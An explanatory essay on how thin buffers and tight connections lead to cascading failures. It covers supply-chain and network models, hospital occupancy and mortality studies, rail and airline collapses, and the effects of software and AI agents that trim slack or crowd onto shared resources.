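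On a plot of stock level against shock size, a line separates the economies that survive from those that collapse. In one set of simulations, where each firm needed six inputs and aimed to hold 3.6 periods' worth of each, the line was at a shock size of about 0.78. As shocks approached that size, total output became much more volatile than productivity. This amplification roughly doubled each time the distance to the line shrank to a quarter of its previous value. Beyond the line, a large economy will almost surely collapse eventually, with every firm's output falling to practically nothing and never recovering.

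Martin and colleagues also derived the line mathematically for goods that spoil almost completely within a period. Let s be the stock left after spoilage, as a multiple of what one period's production needs. When K is large, the unluckiest of a firm's K suppliers sees its productivity fall from one period to the next by a factor of about e^(−2σ√(ln K)). The output of the worst-hit suppliers, compared with the average, then changes each period by a factor of

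s × e^(−2σ√(ln K)).

If this is above 1, stocks make up the loss and the shortage heals. If it is below 1, the shortage deepens as it passes from firm to firm. The critical shock size is therefore

σ = ln s / (2√(ln K)).

For firms with six inputs and twice the stock they need, this gives a critical shock size of 0.26. With shocks of 0.2, the factor is 1.17 and firms recover from shortages. With shocks of 0.3, it is 0.90, so each round of shortage is 10% worse than the last. If the firms redesign their products to need twelve inputs, the critical shock size falls to 0.22, and they would need about 13% more stock to bring it back to 0.26.

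An economy can look healthy for a long time when its shocks are only slightly larger than the critical size. The expected number of periods before collapse is about the critical size divided by the excess over it. Collapse therefore takes about ten periods on average if shocks are 10% too large, and about a hundred if they are 1% too large.

A small test shock wouldn't reveal the problem, because the economy recovers from small shocks on both sides of the line. If every firm's output dips by 1%, stocks cover the gap and production returns to its old level. Collapse begins when one firm's shortage exceeds its customers' stocks, and their own customers then run short. The growing swings in total output would be a better guide, if anyone could separate them from swings with other causes.

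Firms must keep replacing stock that spoils, which takes inputs and productivity, so the economy can support only a limited amount. Above a certain shock size, no level of stock prevents collapse.

Alternative suppliers can reduce the margin a firm needs. Suppose each firm needs K inputs, can choose among M suppliers for each, and buys from the most productive one at every step. For small M, the critical shock size rises with the square root of M, so having four suppliers instead of one doubles it. Once M exceeds ln K / ln 2, the fragile state disappears. This is because, if each supplier independently has an even chance of a bad period, all M suppliers of one input have a bad period together with probability only 1/2^M. With ten inputs and four suppliers for each, the average number of inputs in trouble is 10/16, which is less than one.

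This protection works only if shocks are independent and firms can switch suppliers before the shortage spreads. Four suppliers that all buy from the same mine would offer much less protection. Martin and colleagues say that neither assumption is realistic, and that large shocks hitting everyone could still cause crises.

The model has no prices, and its firms are all alike. The paper defends leaving prices out because a higher price can't produce a missing part by next week. This seems reasonable for short disruptions but less so for long ones, when high prices would draw in new producers. The paper also argues that firms will drift towards the line because stocks cost money. This is plausible, but it isn't a result of the model, which has no storage costs.

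### How many further failures does each failure cause?

A *cascade* is a chain of failures in which each one helps to cause the next. The *branching ratio* is the average number of failures that each failure directly causes. Suppose every firm supplies ten customers, and each customer has a 9% chance of holding too little stock to get through a missed delivery. The branching ratio is then 0.9. With eleven customers per firm, it is 0.99.

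If the ratio is below 1, a cascade eventually dies out, and its average size, counting the first failure, is 1/(1 − ratio). If the ratio is above 1, a single failure can spread through the whole system. When the ratio is near 1, cascade sizes become very uneven. Bouchaud gives the standard result that the chance of a cascade of size S is proportional to S^(−3/2) up to a cut-off of about 1/(1 − ratio)². Raising the ratio from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the average cascade ten times as large and raises the cut-off from about 100 failures to about 10,000.

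The next table shows what this means if the number of failures that each one causes varies purely by chance (a Poisson distribution).

| Branching ratio | Average size | First failure causes no others | More than 100 failures | More than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | practically never | practically never |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1 in 60 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 1 in 14 | 1 in 60 |

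A manager who judges by the typical incident would hardly notice the change from 0.9 to 0.99, since most failures still cause at most one or two others. But cascades of more than 1,000 failures become over a thousand times as likely. At 0.99, these large cascades make up 1 in 60 cascades and contain about three-quarters of all failures. A record of a few dozen incidents could easily include none of them.

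Slack lowers the ratio, and new links often raise it. In the example, adding a customer to every firm had the same effect as raising each firm's chance of having too little stock from 9% to 9.9%. Real ratios are hard to measure because records rarely show which failure caused which. Bouchaud cites one estimate of about 0.9 for inflation, where a firm that raises its price pushes its customers to raise theirs.

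The calculation assumes that failures act separately and that the ratio stays the same throughout the cascade. But a customer that loses two suppliers at once is in more danger than the ratio implies. Managers who hear of trouble may also bring in emergency stock, which lowers the ratio partway through.

### When connection protects

Connection can also reduce the slack that systems need. If four depots each face demand with a standard deviation of 20 seals, each needs a buffer of 47 seals to cover demand in 99% of periods, like the seal maker in the previous section. That makes 188 seals in total. If demand at each depot is independent of demand at the others, highs at some depots partly offset lows at others. The standard deviation of total demand is then 40, rather than the 80 it would be if demand at all four rose and fell together, and a shared buffer of 93 seals gives the same 99% coverage.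 This effect, called *risk pooling*, is also why ten servers that share a queue answered faster than one server at the same utilisation.

Pooling also halves the average number of missing seals, but shortages then affect every depot at once. With separate stocks, at least one depot runs short in about 4 periods out of 100, and all four run short together about once in 100 million periods. The shared stock runs out in 1 period out of 100, and then no depot has a reserve of its own. The saving in buffer stock depends on demand being independent across depots. If the correlation between any two depots is 0.5, the shared buffer has to be 147, so the saving shrinks from a half to about a fifth. A heatwave that breaks the same pumps everywhere would remove most of the remaining saving.

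*Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) reviews threshold models in which connection has a similar double effect. In Watts's model, the best known, a node fails when more than a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If that fraction is one-fifth, a node with three neighbours fails when one of them does, while a node with ten can lose two and keep working. Large cascades occur only at intermediate levels of connection, because a failure cannot spread far when there are very few links, and when there are very many, each node has enough working neighbours to keep it from failing.

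In the delay model, by contrast, an extra link can only delay a task. The effect of a link depends on what it is for. A second maker of the same chip gives a factory another source, but adding a second type of chip to the product adds a part that can hold up production. A count of connections that mixes the two kinds of link is not much use for judging a margin.

Some links between systems both help and harm them. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied pairs of networks connected this way, with power grids in mind. Units of load land on nodes at random. A node with more load than links passes one unit along each link, which may overload its neighbours. A small share of the load disappears on the way, so it doesn't build up indefinitely. Each node has one link to the other network with probability p.

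Raising p from 0.0005 to 0.075, which gives about one node in 13 a link to the other network, reduced the chance that a cascade would cover more than half of a network by 70%, because the other network could absorb excess load. With still more links, large cascades became more common again. The other network could now send its own overloads across, and each new link raised the amount of load that the whole system could hold, so cascades could involve more load. An intermediate level of connection is therefore best for each network.

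The best level of connection depends on which cascades are to be reduced, and in which network. Two networks that connect to reduce their own largest cascades can make the largest cascades across the combined system bigger. The level that minimises large cascades also brings more small ones, which are minimised by isolation. If the two networks differ, for example in load or capacity, their best levels differ too, so only one network can be at its best level. Brummitt and colleagues add that the network with more capacity causes larger cascades in the other, which could lead to an arms race for capacity.

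They checked their approximate mathematics, a version of the branching calculation above, against simulations on the layouts of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. The results agreed well, but this tests the mathematics, not how electricity behaves. In the model, overload goes only to direct neighbours, whereas in other overload models that Artime and colleagues describe, one failure can overload nodes far away. I would not read 0.075 as a target for any real grid.

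### Gradual and abrupt collapse

How a system behaves just past its critical point matters almost as much as where the point is. In the delay model, a buffer 0.01 too small adds only 0.01 of delay per step, so a planner who cuts slightly too far has time to notice. Mutual dependence can remove that time. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the station's electricity.

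The cascade starts when a random share of the stations fail, and their computers fail with them. The remaining stations may then form several disconnected groups. Only the largest group keeps working, so the stations outside it fail, along with their computers. Those losses break up the computer network, so the computers outside its largest group fail, along with their stations. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

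The next table compares this with a single network that has no such partner. In both cases, links are random and each node has four on average. The figures follow from the paper's equations.

| Share of nodes that fail at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
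| 60% | 26% | 0% |

The single network shrinks steadily and falls apart only when 75% of its nodes have failed. The interdependent pair does nearly as well at first, then drops from 37% of its nodes working to none when another 1% fail. Even before any failures, two interdependent networks need an average of about 2.46 links per node to hold together, compared with 1 for a single network.

Features that protect a single network can also make interdependent networks more vulnerable. In a single network, a few *hubs* with many links keep the rest connected when random nodes fail, but in the interdependent pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail when that node does. Buldyrev and colleagues found that interdependent networks with the same average number of links per node were more vulnerable to random failures when the links were spread more unevenly, the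 opposite of the usual result for a single network.

The model leaves out most of what operators would do. Each node depends on exactly one partner chosen at random, and has no battery or manual control. Nodes outside the largest group fail at once, although a small island of power stations and customers might keep running on its own for a while. The sharp drop at one exact value occurs only in infinitely large networks. In finite networks, some survive and others don't across a range of initial failure sizes, and this range narrows as the network grows.

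The supply economy of Martin and colleagues falls between these cases. Its volatility rises smoothly as it nears its threshold, and a small overshoot leaves plenty of time before the economy collapses, but the collapse is still total.

Weaker dependence between networks can turn an abrupt collapse back into a gradual one. According to Artime and colleagues, this happens when enough nodes can work without a partner in the other network. For example, a control centre with its own diesel generator can work independently until the fuel runs out. It helps most if the best-connected nodes are among the independent ones. Other options are to pair nodes that have similar numbers of links and to give the hubs extra protection.

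## Do systems with less slack really fail more often?

The thresholds in the models above follow from rules the modellers chose, but real managers can call in extra staff, turn customers away or improvise. Field data are needed to show whether thin margins cause sudden harm or only a little more harm with each cut. Much of the best evidence comes from hospitals, because they count their patients every night and record deaths.

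### Death rates in full hospitals

In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) analysed records from 2004 and 2005 for 82,280 patients with one of six dangerous conditions, such as stroke, pneumonia or heart attack, in 83 German hospitals. For each day of a patient's first week, they compared the chance of dying with the highest occupancy the patient had experienced so far in their department. They adjusted for age, other illnesses, season, weekday and differences between departments.

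The study found no detectable effect on deaths up to an occupancy of 92.5%, but the risk climbed steeply above that level. Patients who had been exposed to occupancy above the threshold died at a rate of 757 per 100,000 per day, and each percentage point above it accounted for about 34 of those 757 deaths. About one patient in six had been exposed. The study attributes 78 of the 541 deaths in this group, or one in seven, to crowding. Those 78 are only about one in 55 of all 4,247 deaths in the sample, so a hospital that looked only at its overall death rate would probably miss the effect.

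Kuntz and colleagues think that the death rate stays flat at first because hospitals use up their slack in stages. Empty beds fill up. Managers then ask for overtime, hire agency staff and cancel planned operations, and nurses and doctors work harder. When these measures run out, staff start to cut corners with seriously ill patients, and stress makes them more error-prone. They infer this from other research, since hospital discharge records don't measure stress or corner-cutting.

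The threshold held up in several checks. A model with one bend fitted better than a straight line, and when the team allowed up to nine bends, the best fit still had one. Doctors in a full hospital may send healthier patients home early, which leaves sicker ones behind and makes crowding look deadlier than it is. A model that allowed for this put the threshold at 92.4%.

The study's main weakness is its measure of capacity. The team had no reliable count of working beds, so they used the highest number of patients each department held on any night. A department with 40 beds that never held more than 30 patients would count as full at 30. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 88.9% to 96.0%. Managers therefore can't rely on 92.5% of official beds as a safe limit.

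If the threshold is real, neighbouring hospitals can save lives by sharing patients, because an emptier hospital can take patients from a full one at almost no extra risk. If risk instead rose in a straight line with occupancy, transferring a patient would only move the risk to the other hospital. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that pooling among nearby hospitals would have prevented 34% of the deaths due to high occupancy.

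Busy departments might also receive sicker patients, which makes it hard to tell how many deaths crowding causes. Gutierrez and Rubli (2020), in *Shocks to Hospital Occupancy and Mortality*, avoided this problem by studying the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which filled Mexican hospitals for reasons unrelated to their other patients. They followed 612 public hospitals week by week and used respiratory infections at nearby clinics to predict each hospital's extra admissions. A one-standard-deviation rise in respiratory admissions led to 38% more deaths from other causes, although admissions for those causes didn't change.

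Gutierrez and Rubli then sorted the local outbreaks into five groups by size. Outbreaks in the four smaller groups had no effect on deaths among other patients, but those in the largest group had a strong effect. Admissions rose in proportion to the size of the outbreak, so the jump in deaths suggests a threshold beyond which hospitals cope less well. Doctors may have recorded some flu deaths under another cause, such as heart disease, which would exaggerate the effect, but this would not easily explain why the effect appears only in the largest outbreaks.

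Other studies agree that crowding does harm but don't find a threshold, often because their methods couldn't detect one. Sharma, Moffa and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, used 1.15 million cases from 102 Swiss hospitals. Each extra day of high occupancy raised the odds of death within 14 days by 2%. They object to a single threshold for all hospitals, and their own cut-offs range from 42% to 96%. But they defined high occupancy as each hospital's busiest 15% of days, so this range mostly reflects how full each hospital usually is. Comparing those days with all the rest also can't show whether risk jumps at some level of occupancy or rises steadily.

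Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani (2022), in *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality*, studied English public hospitals from 2010 to 2018. Occupancy that was five percentage points higher was associated with 1.1% more deaths overall and 3.1% more after surgery. They found no link for heart attack, stroke or hip fracture, which are among the conditions in the German study. They used yearly averages, which don't distinguish a hospital that is 90% full every day from one that alternates between 80% and 100%. They also say their results are not causal.

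*The Association Between Hospital Occupancy and Mortality Among Medicare Patients* (2020) points the other way. Californian patients aged 65 or over were less likely to die in hospital when the hospital was fuller. Deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose with occupancy on the day of discharge, so part of the explanation seems to be that full hospitals discharge patients who then die elsewhere. The researchers couldn't explain the rest. Deaths in hospital are therefore an unreliable measure of crowding's effects. Kuntz and colleagues counted patients who went home in the first week as survivors, so they would have missed any who died afterwards.

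*The Consequences of Hospital Crowding* (Dague, Ukert and Radcliff, 2026) uses 8.27 million discharges from 341 Texas hospitals to study unexpected surges in emergency admissions. Daily emergency admissions averaged 11% of staffed beds. When they were ten percentage points higher, deaths in hospital rose by 2.66%. A former hospital executive told the researchers that on such days staff check on patients less often and skip time-consuming tasks such as turning them in bed, which fits the German explanation. The model assumes that deaths rise in a straight line with admissions, so it can't show whether the harm jumps at some level of crowding.

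The Texas effect was about three times as large in rural hospitals as in urban ones, although rural hospitals tend to be emptier. In Mexico, too, the extra deaths came mainly from hospitals with fewer than 19 beds and those without intensive care. Random variation in demand explains part of this. If the number of patients who need a bed follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 80% of capacity, a hospital with 10 beds has too few on about 18% of days, and one with 100 beds on about 1%. A small hospital can therefore have a much thinner margin than a large one at the same utilisation.

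Beds are also only a proxy for staff. *A multivariable analysis to predict variations in hospital mortality*, which covers English hospitals, found that occupancy predicted death rates, but its effect was only about a third as large as that of the number of doctors per bed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the odds of death rose well before beds ran out. In *COVID-19-specific Prefectural Hospital Bed Utilization Rate and In-hospital Mortality Among COVID-19 Patients*, a Japanese study, they were 1.9 times as high when 50% to 75% of Covid beds were in use as when fewer than 25% were, and 2.2 times as high above 75%. The risk seems to have risen gradually rather than jumping at a threshold, though patients in the worst waves may also have been sicker in ways the data didn't capture.

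### French firms without Chinese parts

China's first lockdown, in early 2020, cut many foreign firms off from their Chinese suppliers. Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean (2022), in *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains*, compared French firms that had been buying inputs from China just before the lockdown with similar firms that hadn't. Between February and June, the exposed firms' domestic sales fell by 5.5% and their exports by 5%, relative to the others. Exports fell because firms temporarily withdrew from markets they served only occasionally.

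Firms with relatively large stocks coped better, as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because firms choose their own stock levels, and a well-run firm might both hold more parts and handle a crisis better. The comparison firms may also have bought from exposed firms, in which case the true loss was larger than 5.5%. The study doesn't test for a critical stock level.

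Buying from several countries didn't help firms in the French study. The French team's VoxEU summary for non-specialists, *Supply chain disruptions and mitigation strategies*, reports "no evidence that geographic diversification helped". Martin and colleagues, whose simulated economy became safer when firms could switch suppliers, mistakenly cite the study as evidence that diversified firms lost less.

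The finding doesn't refute the simulation, whose result depends on independent shocks and fast switching. Within weeks of the Chinese lockdown, other countries were closing their own factories. Suppliers elsewhere may also have had no spare output, since every stranded customer was asking for it. The study counted countries, so it doesn't show whether a second supplier in the same country would have helped. Still, a firm that had cut its stocks because it bought from three countries would have been poorly protected.

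### Two transport collapses

Snow fell on the Netherlands on Friday 3 February 2012, and for several hours that day and the next, very few trains ran around Amsterdam and Utrecht. The *Dagrapport* (2012), a daily log from the track manager ProRail, lists 195 infrastructure faults on the Thursday, 272 on the Friday and 390 on the Saturday. Urgent failures of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks, rose from 8 to 23 to 39 over the same three days.

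The weather was within the tracks' specification, which was for 10 to 20 cm of snow an hour at −10°C in a strong wind. Engineers were supposed to repair points within 30 minutes but took more than two hours on average. With 23 failures a day, two-hour repairs keep an average of about two sets of points out of action at any moment, compared with about half a set if repairs take 30 minutes.

The timetable was also full. ProRail and NS, the main passenger operator, had agreed to cut trains from it in advance if forecasters expected enough snow, but the forecast, which proved unreliable, was below that level. So trains, drivers and conductors started the day on the normal, tightly linked schedule, and staff began to miss their next trains.

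Investigators nevertheless concluded that the faults and missed connections had disrupted the service but had not caused its collapse. They blamed much of the collapse on how controllers adjusted the daily service. In Woods's terms, the control rooms were saturated, because trains, crews and repairs needed new plans faster than people could make them. Spare minutes in the timetable would have helped only indirectly, by leaving controllers with fewer decisions to make.

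The remedy was to cut the number of trains sooner. According to Boom Management's *Spoorchaos in winter door gebrekkige aansturing en communicatie*, the minister responsible wanted the railways to put certainty above capacity. *Programma winterweer op het spoor Evaluatie winter 2012/2013* describes the aim for the next winter as staying "in control" as far as possible when several faults happened at once, and using a reduced timetable to keep things from getting worse.

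Southwest Airlines had a similar collapse in December 2022, when it cancelled more than 16,000 flights during a winter storm (Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan, 2025, *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters*). Other US airlines faced the same storm and recovered much sooner, so the weather can explain how the trouble began but not how long it lasted. The cancellations left pilots and cabin crew in the wrong cities. The software that matched crews to flights couldn't keep up, and schedulers had to rebuild the assignments by hand. Southwest recovered by flying only about a third of its timetable for several days.

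Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, told a US Senate committee in February 2023 that its winter operations had not been resilient enough. The pilots' union blamed years of underinvestment in software. Each side had an interest in its own account. The US Department of Transportation fined the airline $140 million in December 2023, but for its treatment of passengers, so the fine doesn't settle the technical cause. Old software, a tight crew schedule and the storm probably all contributed, but the evidence doesn't show how much each one did.

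Both cases show how a shortage of replanning capacity can turn one day of disruption into several. Like Rasmussen's ferry example, they can't show how often that happens, because they leave out the snowstorms that equally tight schedules got through.

### Does competition push systems to the edge?

Bouchaud and his colleagues claim more broadly that the pressure to save money pushes whole economies towards their critical point and keeps them near it, a process physicists call *self-organised criticality*. The standard example is a sandpile that grows grain by grain. Its slope steepens until sand starts to slide, and the slides flatten it again, so the pile stays near the steepest slope it can hold, where one more grain may move a few others or half the pile. Bouchaud sees similar feedback in epidemics, where people take precautions when cases surge and relax when cases fall, so that each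 patient infects about one other. In an economy, cost-cutting would move the system towards its critical point and crises would move it back.

Some buffers have shrunk steadily. Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani note that English hospitals had 7% fewer general and acute beds in 2019/20 than in 2010/11 but only 4% fewer occupied beds, so occupancy rose from 87% to 90%. This looks like a drift towards the German threshold, although the two studies measure capacity differently. However, tight public budgets and shorter hospital stays explain the trend at least as well as competition does. National guidance for 2020/21 was also meant to limit the rise, setting an occupancy ceiling of 92%. Some small Swiss hospitals, by contrast, were less than half full on most days.

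The sandpile theory is also consistent with growing buffers, because it predicts that crises restore them. Swiss Federal Railways put spare minutes back into its timetable, which fits the theory but is also what good management would do. A useful test of the theory needs a prediction that other explanations don't make.

Researchers usually look for signs of a critical point in the distribution of failure sizes. Near such a point, sizes should follow a *power law*, in which the chance of a failure of size S is proportional to S raised to a fixed negative power. This gives a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. Salvaña and colleagues plotted the number of US airports disrupted at once and found a nearly straight line (R² = 0.949) with an exponent of 2.4. They concluded that US air traffic is in a self-organised critical state.

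A straight line on a logarithmic chart is weak evidence of a power law, because other distributions can look straight too. In a *lognormal* distribution, for example, the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, and no critical point is involved. If a lognormal has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.43 in the natural logarithm, a straight line fitted to its logarithmic chart between sizes 1 and 300 has an exponent of 2.4 and an R² of 0.98, which is higher than for the airport data. The difference between the two distributions matters for sizes that nobody has seen yet. At size 3,000, ten times the largest size in the fit, the power law predicts a failure probability about 340 times that of the lognormal.

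Salvaña and colleagues' own simulations show the same problem. In one setting, half the stress from a failed airport disappeared instead of passing to its neighbours, and no cascade reached more than 16 airports. Although that system is far from critical, the team could still fit power laws to it, with exponents between 3.2 and 3.7. They also describe US aviation as a hub-and-spoke network, in which most traffic passes through a few large airports, but Southwest, their opening example, is known for flying largely point to point.

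Even a true power law wouldn't prove that a system is near a critical point. Suppose a disruption doubles in size every hour until staff contain it, and they have a 62% chance of doing so in any given hour. The chance that it reaches size S is then S^(−1.4), which is a power law with the same exponent as the airport fit (the exponent for the chance of reaching a size is one less than the exponent for the chance of being exactly that size). Carlson and Doyle's designed forest also produces power laws, because the designer protects best against the most common sparks. Large storms can also cause large disruptions without any cascade. The airline record, which covers 1987 to 2025, includes the closure of US airspace in September 2001 and the Covid-19 pandemic.

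Blackout sizes also have a long tail. In 2003, a line failure in Ohio set off a cascade that affected more than 50 million people. But records contain few very large events. If sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, a list of 200 failures should contain about eight that are more than ten times the size of the smallest, and probably none more than a hundred times. Eight events are too few to tell a power law, which is a straight line on a log-log plot, from a distribution that curves slightly.

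Bouchaud acknowledges that "we have many more narratives than we have hard empirical evidence." He also points out that economies can swing wildly without being near a critical point. Firms that overreact to one another can produce endless chaotic cycles, but these needn't have power-law sizes or a long memory. Criticality should produce both, so data on how long the effects of disturbances last could help to distinguish it from chaotic cycles.

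He finds the strongest support in financial markets, where many large price jumps come without any news. Statistical models of trading also attribute close to 100% of activity to earlier activity, which would mean a branching ratio near 1. However, trading also clusters because people trade at the same hours, and a model that assumes a steady background rate will count some of that clustering as feedback. Markets are also a special case because traders can react to each other in milliseconds, while a factory takes weeks to run down its stock.

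The evidence that harm rises faster than load is much better than the evidence that systems are generally pulled towards criticality, the point at which failures start to spread. The evidence on load is strongest for hospitals, where a German study of individual patients and a Mexican study that used an outside shock both found little effect until load was very high. The pull towards criticality is a conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to track the buffers of many organisations through quiet years and crises, and check whether they settle near the critical point or rise and fall with budgets.

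## What changes when AI does the optimising?

The buffers in these field studies changed slowly. English hospitals, for example, took nine years to lose 7% of their beds. Software can resize buffers several times a day, for thousands of systems at once, and often from forecasts that no manager has checked. This could thin a margin much faster than people would, but it could also move slack to where it is more useful.

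### Better forecasts and smaller buffers

Under the newsvendor rule, halving forecast errors halves the buffer a company needs. If better software halves the seal maker's errors, the company can cut its buffer from 47 seals to 23 and keep its 99% service level, with no apparent downside.

The smaller buffer gives less protection against events the forecast doesn't cover. Suppose a heatwave adds 40 seals to demand, and neither the old forecast nor the new one predicts it. With the old buffer, the seal maker runs short in 37% of heatwaves, and the average shortage is 5 seals. With the new buffer, it runs short in 95% of them, and the average shortage is 17. The old buffer wasn't sized for heatwaves, but it covered most of them because slack meant for large everyday errors also helps with other problems.

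Whether the cut still pays depends on how often heatwaves come. If a missing seal costs everyone combined 99 and an unsold one costs 1, the smaller buffer is cheaper when heatwaves come less than about once in 44 periods. For weekly orders, that threshold is a little more than one heatwave a year. At that rate, two years of records would include at least one heatwave about nine times out of ten, so a careful seal maker could probably work out whether the cut pays. Rarer and larger shocks are harder to assess because a short record is likely to contain none of them.

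Forecasts can also widen a margin. CSIS's *AI for the Grid*, an overview from a Washington think tank, notes that predicting a spike in electricity demand hours or days ahead lets operators schedule reserves in time to avoid blackouts. Similarly, a seal maker with a week's warning of the heatwave could order 40 extra seals and hold no more than usual for the rest of the year. This works only if the forecast catches the event. RAND, a US research institute, warns that AI on the grid could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that its training data barely cover.

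### Automatic trimming at Google

The best field data on software that trims slack come from Google's data centres. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that decides how much memory and processor time each program may use. A program runs as many copies, and a copy that exceeds its memory limit can be shut down. Engineers who set limits by hand therefore guess high, and charging them for what they reserved had only a limited effect.

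Autopilot sets limits based on recent use. One version calculates them from statistics over a moving window of past readings. The machine-learning version runs many variants of that calculation with different safety margins and picks the one that would have worked best for the job in the past. The team compared 5,000 jobs of each kind over a month. A *hard* limit shuts a task down as soon as the task exceeds it, while a *soft* limit does so only when the machine is short of memory.

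| How the limit was set | Average slack | Days without a memory failure | Failures per task per day | Days with serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 98.7% | 0.069 | 807 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 97.5% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, moving window | 31% | over 99.5% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | over 99.5% | 0.013 | 98 |

Slack here is the share of its reserved memory that a job left unused even near its daily peak, measured for each job on each day. The learning version had half the slack of the better hand-set group, and serious failures fell about tenfold. Both could fall because the hand-set limits were generous overall but poorly matched to what individual jobs needed. Engineers changed limits only 334 times in a month across 10,000 jobs, so many must have been out of date.

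The learning version allowed more small failures than the moving window. Google's engineers write most programs to survive the loss of a task, and a load balancer passes the lost task's work to the others, so the designers accepted occasional failures to save memory.

The owners of large jobs had to agree to the switch, so this was not a randomised experiment. Jobs with awkward memory needs may have stayed with hand-set limits and made that group look worse. To check, the team followed 500 jobs that switched in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% to 20%, and unused memory fell from the equivalent of 1,870 machines to 162. Days with at least one memory failure fell from 348 to 48. Selection can't easily explain such a large change within the same jobs, although the sample includes only jobs for which the switch worked.

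The results mostly cover ordinary months. In the moving-window version, the weight of a memory reading halves every 48 hours, so a reading from 30 days ago counts about 1/33,000 as much as today's. A surge that comes once a year therefore has almost no effect on the limit. A job's own record also doesn't show what would happen if another data centre failed and its traffic were redirected to the job. Autopilot has a setting that raises limits to leave room for this, but the job's owner has to turn it on.

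The slack that protects against such a failure therefore has to be held across the whole fleet, and someone has to refuse to fill it. Holding it there is reasonable, since a shared reserve can cover whichever job needs it. But Rzadca and colleagues also value tighter limits because these free capacity and slow the purchase of new machines, so some of the freed memory goes to growth.

Raising a task's limit can also disrupt other tasks. If the task no longer fits on its machine, the machine may shut down less important tasks, which restart elsewhere and can push out others. Google had reduced its number of priority levels to shorten these chains of shutdowns. Autopilot changes limits a few hundred times more often than people do, but on about 70% of days a job's limits don't change.

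Later work trims the slack between tasks as well as within them. Tasks rarely all peak at once, so operators can promise the tasks on a machine more processor time in total than it has. In *Take it to the Limit*, Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021) predicted each machine's combined peak and used it to decide how much to promise. On Google's production machines, this raised usable processor capacity by 10% to 16%. *Coach* (2025) extends this sharing to all of a cloud platform's resources, using patterns in when customers need them. Both methods pool risk, like the four depots that shared a buffer, and are similarly exposed if everyone's demand peaks together.

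### When many systems make the same mistake

Suppose the four depots that share a buffer all use the same forecasting model, and it fails to predict a heatwave. All four forecasts are then wrong at the same time, so the shared buffer has to be almost as large as four separate ones combined. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar models *algorithmic monoculture*.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, that a flaw in a shared model or data source can reach organisations that otherwise look independent. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) note in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that a few leading models and datasets dominate the field. Neither work measures how often errors coincide.

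Finance has a precedent that predates today's AI. In the week of 6 August 2007, several funds that used statistical models to choose shares lost heavily within three days, although the US stock market ended the week slightly higher. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later argued that one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry. Other funds had found similar patterns in the same price data and held similar shares, so they lost money too, and some had to sell as well. Each fund had spread its money over hundreds of companies, which protected it against trouble at any one of them but not against sales by its competitors. Funds keep their holdings secret, so this explanation rests on indirect evidence.

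*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests for similar crowding in current language models. Sixteen agents running the same model each had one job to finish on either of two simulated servers. The larger server could process six jobs per round and the smaller one two. In a version with no faults, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received. All sixteen chose the larger server. The ten it rejected then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still left all moved back. When the researchers hid the request counts, most rejected agents tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

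In the main experiment, the larger server had recovered from a fault, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. The team correctly told the nine remaining agents that one request had just succeeded there. With one round left, the two servers together could finish eight of the nine jobs. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to the recovered server, so six jobs finished and the smaller server, a quarter of the total capacity, stood idle. The fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, leaned towards the smaller server and finished 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had independently chosen the larger server with a probability of 74%, the average would have been 7.4 jobs.

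A small difference between the agents was enough to fix this in some models. When each agent received its own random number, with no instructions about it, the average rose from 6.0 to 7.4 jobs for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 for Gemini. In another test, giving all nine agents the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.1. Agents running GPT-6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 made almost unanimous choices regardless of the numbers they received.

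The loss disappeared when only six jobs remained or when the agents had one more round. Agents choosing the same server did no harm as long as it had room for all their jobs, so a system with plenty of slack could run on identical agents for years without showing the problem.

Whether a group of different models avoids overloading a shared resource can depend on how scarce the resource is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested seven agents running small, older language models, which repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource or hold back. When the resource could serve more than about half of them, a mixed group that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. When it could serve fewer, agents that decided by flipping a weighted coin overloaded it least. With room for only one agent, the coin-flippers would overload it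 in 26% of rounds, while a mixed group that learned and could also form factions did so in 91.5%.

Johnson concludes that model diversity and learning make overload worse when resources are scarce. That is true compared with the coins, but the coins were weighted using the capacity, which the models never saw. Among the groups that learned, a monoculture of identical agents did worst under scarcity, because all seven could end up acting as one herd. This result was calculated rather than found by experiment.

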